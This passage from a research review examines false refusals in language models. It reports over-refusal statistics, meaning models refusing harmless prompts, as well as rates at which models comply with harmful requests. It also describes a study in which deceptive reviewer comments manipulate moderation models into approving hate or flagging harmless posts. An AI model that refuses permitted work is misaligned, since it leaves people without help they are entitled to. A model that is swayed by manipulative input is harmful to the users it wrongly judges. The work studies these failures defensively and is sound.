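| **Llama 3 8B** | | | | |
| General | 57.4% | 44.6% | 100% | 94.7% |
| General and FalseReject | 98.8% | 64.7% | 100% | 95.6% |
| Reasoning | 97.3% | 98.3% | 17.1% | 32.9% |
| Reasoning and FalseReject | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | | | | |
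| General | 65.5% | 53.3% | 100% | 91.8% |
| General and FalseReject | 99.2% | 77.5% | 100% | 94.7% |

Combined with general training data, FalseReject greatly reduced false refusals. The gain was smaller (20 points instead of 41 for Llama, and 24 instead of 34 for Qwen) on OR-Bench, which came from a different system, so some of the improvement probably reflects familiarity with FalseReject's prompt style. The models trained on reasoning examples answered almost everything, harmful or not. FalseReject made them much safer, presumably because its answers describe what could be dangerous about a request.

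These scores have a serious weakness because safe partial help counts as acceptable for both harmless and harmful prompts, and the training answers follow exactly that pattern. A chatbot that gave everyone the same cautious, partial answer would score 100 percent on every test in the table, even if it could not tell a harmless request from a harmful one. A near-perfect score therefore shows that the model rarely refuses a harmless request outright and rarely gives dangerous help, but not that a nurse with an ordinary question about overdoses gets a full answer.

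FalseReject covers more of the loop than OR-Bench, with an attack, a check and retraining. But the pool of models stayed the same throughout, and nobody used the retrained models as targets for a second round. That round could have tested whether they still refused new kinds of harmless prompts, and would have kept the collection from becoming outdated. Zhang and colleagues ran existing jailbreak attacks on the retrained models, which resisted them at least as well as before retraining.

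### Whether harmful requests get through

Training a chatbot to answer harmless prompts that sound alarming could also teach it to answer dangerous ones. Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its January 2024 version refused far fewer of OR-Bench's hard prompts than the March 2023 version, but it also refused only 62 percent of the benchmark's harmful prompts. OpenAI may have changed many other things between the two versions, so this doesn't show that training on borderline prompts was responsible.

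The controlled comparisons found smaller effects. In WildJailbreak, adding both kinds of harmless request raised the share of disguised harmful requests the model answered by 1.5 percentage points. Harmless look-alikes in the training data reduced the resistance of Guo and colleagues' chatbot to attacks by a similar amount.

Developers can also reduce false refusals by changing the answers in the safety data and leaving the prompts alone. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared answers that contain only a statement of refusal with answers that contain only the reasons for refusing. The table shows how often a Llama 3.1 model complied with XSTest's safe prompts and with a set of harmful instructions after training on each kind:

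| Safety examples | Refusal statement: harmless | Refusal statement: harmful | Reasons: harmless | Reasons: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 2% | 71% | 6% |
| 512 | 32% | 0% | 75% | 4% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 0% | 71% | 1% |

Adding more bare refusals to the training data made the model less and less willing to answer harmless prompts, as in Meta's experiment with Llama 2, but adding more reasons hardly changed its compliance. The reasons probably teach the model to link refusal to what makes a request dangerous, whereas a model trained on bare refusals can link it to any word in the prompt. Adding the refusal statement back to the reasons removed the benefit and reduced compliance with harmless prompts to between 36 and 39 percent.

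Training on refusals with reasons sometimes made models slightly less safe. In *Refuse without Refusal*, the model trained on 256 examples with reasons complied with 6 percent of the harmful instructions, compared with 2 percent for bare refusals. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) added reasoning to the safety examples and had similarly mixed results. With the better of its two methods, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model went from answering 71 percent of XSTest's safe prompts to 90 percent, and still answered 2 percent of the unsafe ones. A smaller Gemma model went from answering 74 percent of the safe prompts to 79 percent, and from 10 percent of the unsafe ones to 12 percent.

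### Pushing a moderation model both ways

All these projects treat false refusals as accidents that happen to ordinary users. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) examined a setting in which somebody might cause false alarms deliberately. On some platforms, a language model first decides whether a post is hateful, then decides again after a human reviewer comments on its decision. A dishonest reviewer could use the comment to get a hateful post approved or a harmless one removed.

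The researchers invented such comments for posts from two existing datasets. Some simply contradicted the model. Others proposed a different standard for what counts as hate, gave a misleading reason based on the post, or did both. GPT-5.1 drafted the reasons and people checked them. The table shows how accurate four models were on one dataset, the Implicit Hate Corpus, before and after comments that combined a new standard with a misleading reason:

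| Model | Hateful posts: before | Hateful posts: after | Harmless posts: before | Harmless posts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.7% | 60.5% | 76.8% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 86.0% | 60.7% | 66.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.6% | 57.0% | 35.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 72.8% | 69.9% | 70.6% | 15.1% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 41 percentage points on harmless posts and 20 on hateful ones, so it was generally easier to get a harmless post flagged than a hateful one approved. Lu and colleagues report a wider gap, 70 percent against 23 percent, because they measure each drop relative to the starting accuracy. Relative drops exaggerate the difference for Qwen3-8B, which got few harmless posts right to begin with. Its accuracy fell by slightly more percentage points on the hateful posts.

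The direction in which a model is easier to push also depends on the model and the data. Llama 3.1 was easier to push towards letting hateful posts through. On the other dataset, GPT-5.1 lost about the same number of points in both directions. Gemma4-E4B lost just 3 points on hateful posts but 55 on harmless ones, so a developer who tested only whether hateful posts could get through would have judged it very robust.

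This attack weakens the argument that nobody tries to cause false alarms, which is one reason for looking only for missed harms. Someone who wants a rival's posts removed has a motive to cause one wherever a reviewer's comment or a user's complaint can influence the decision.

Lu and colleagues changed only the comments, not the posts, and did not retrain the models on the failures. Asking the models to reason explicitly, or warning them about misleading comments, reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Retraining would also need honest comments that correct real mistakes. Without them, a model could learn to ignore every reviewer, which would protect it from manipulation but make human review pointless.
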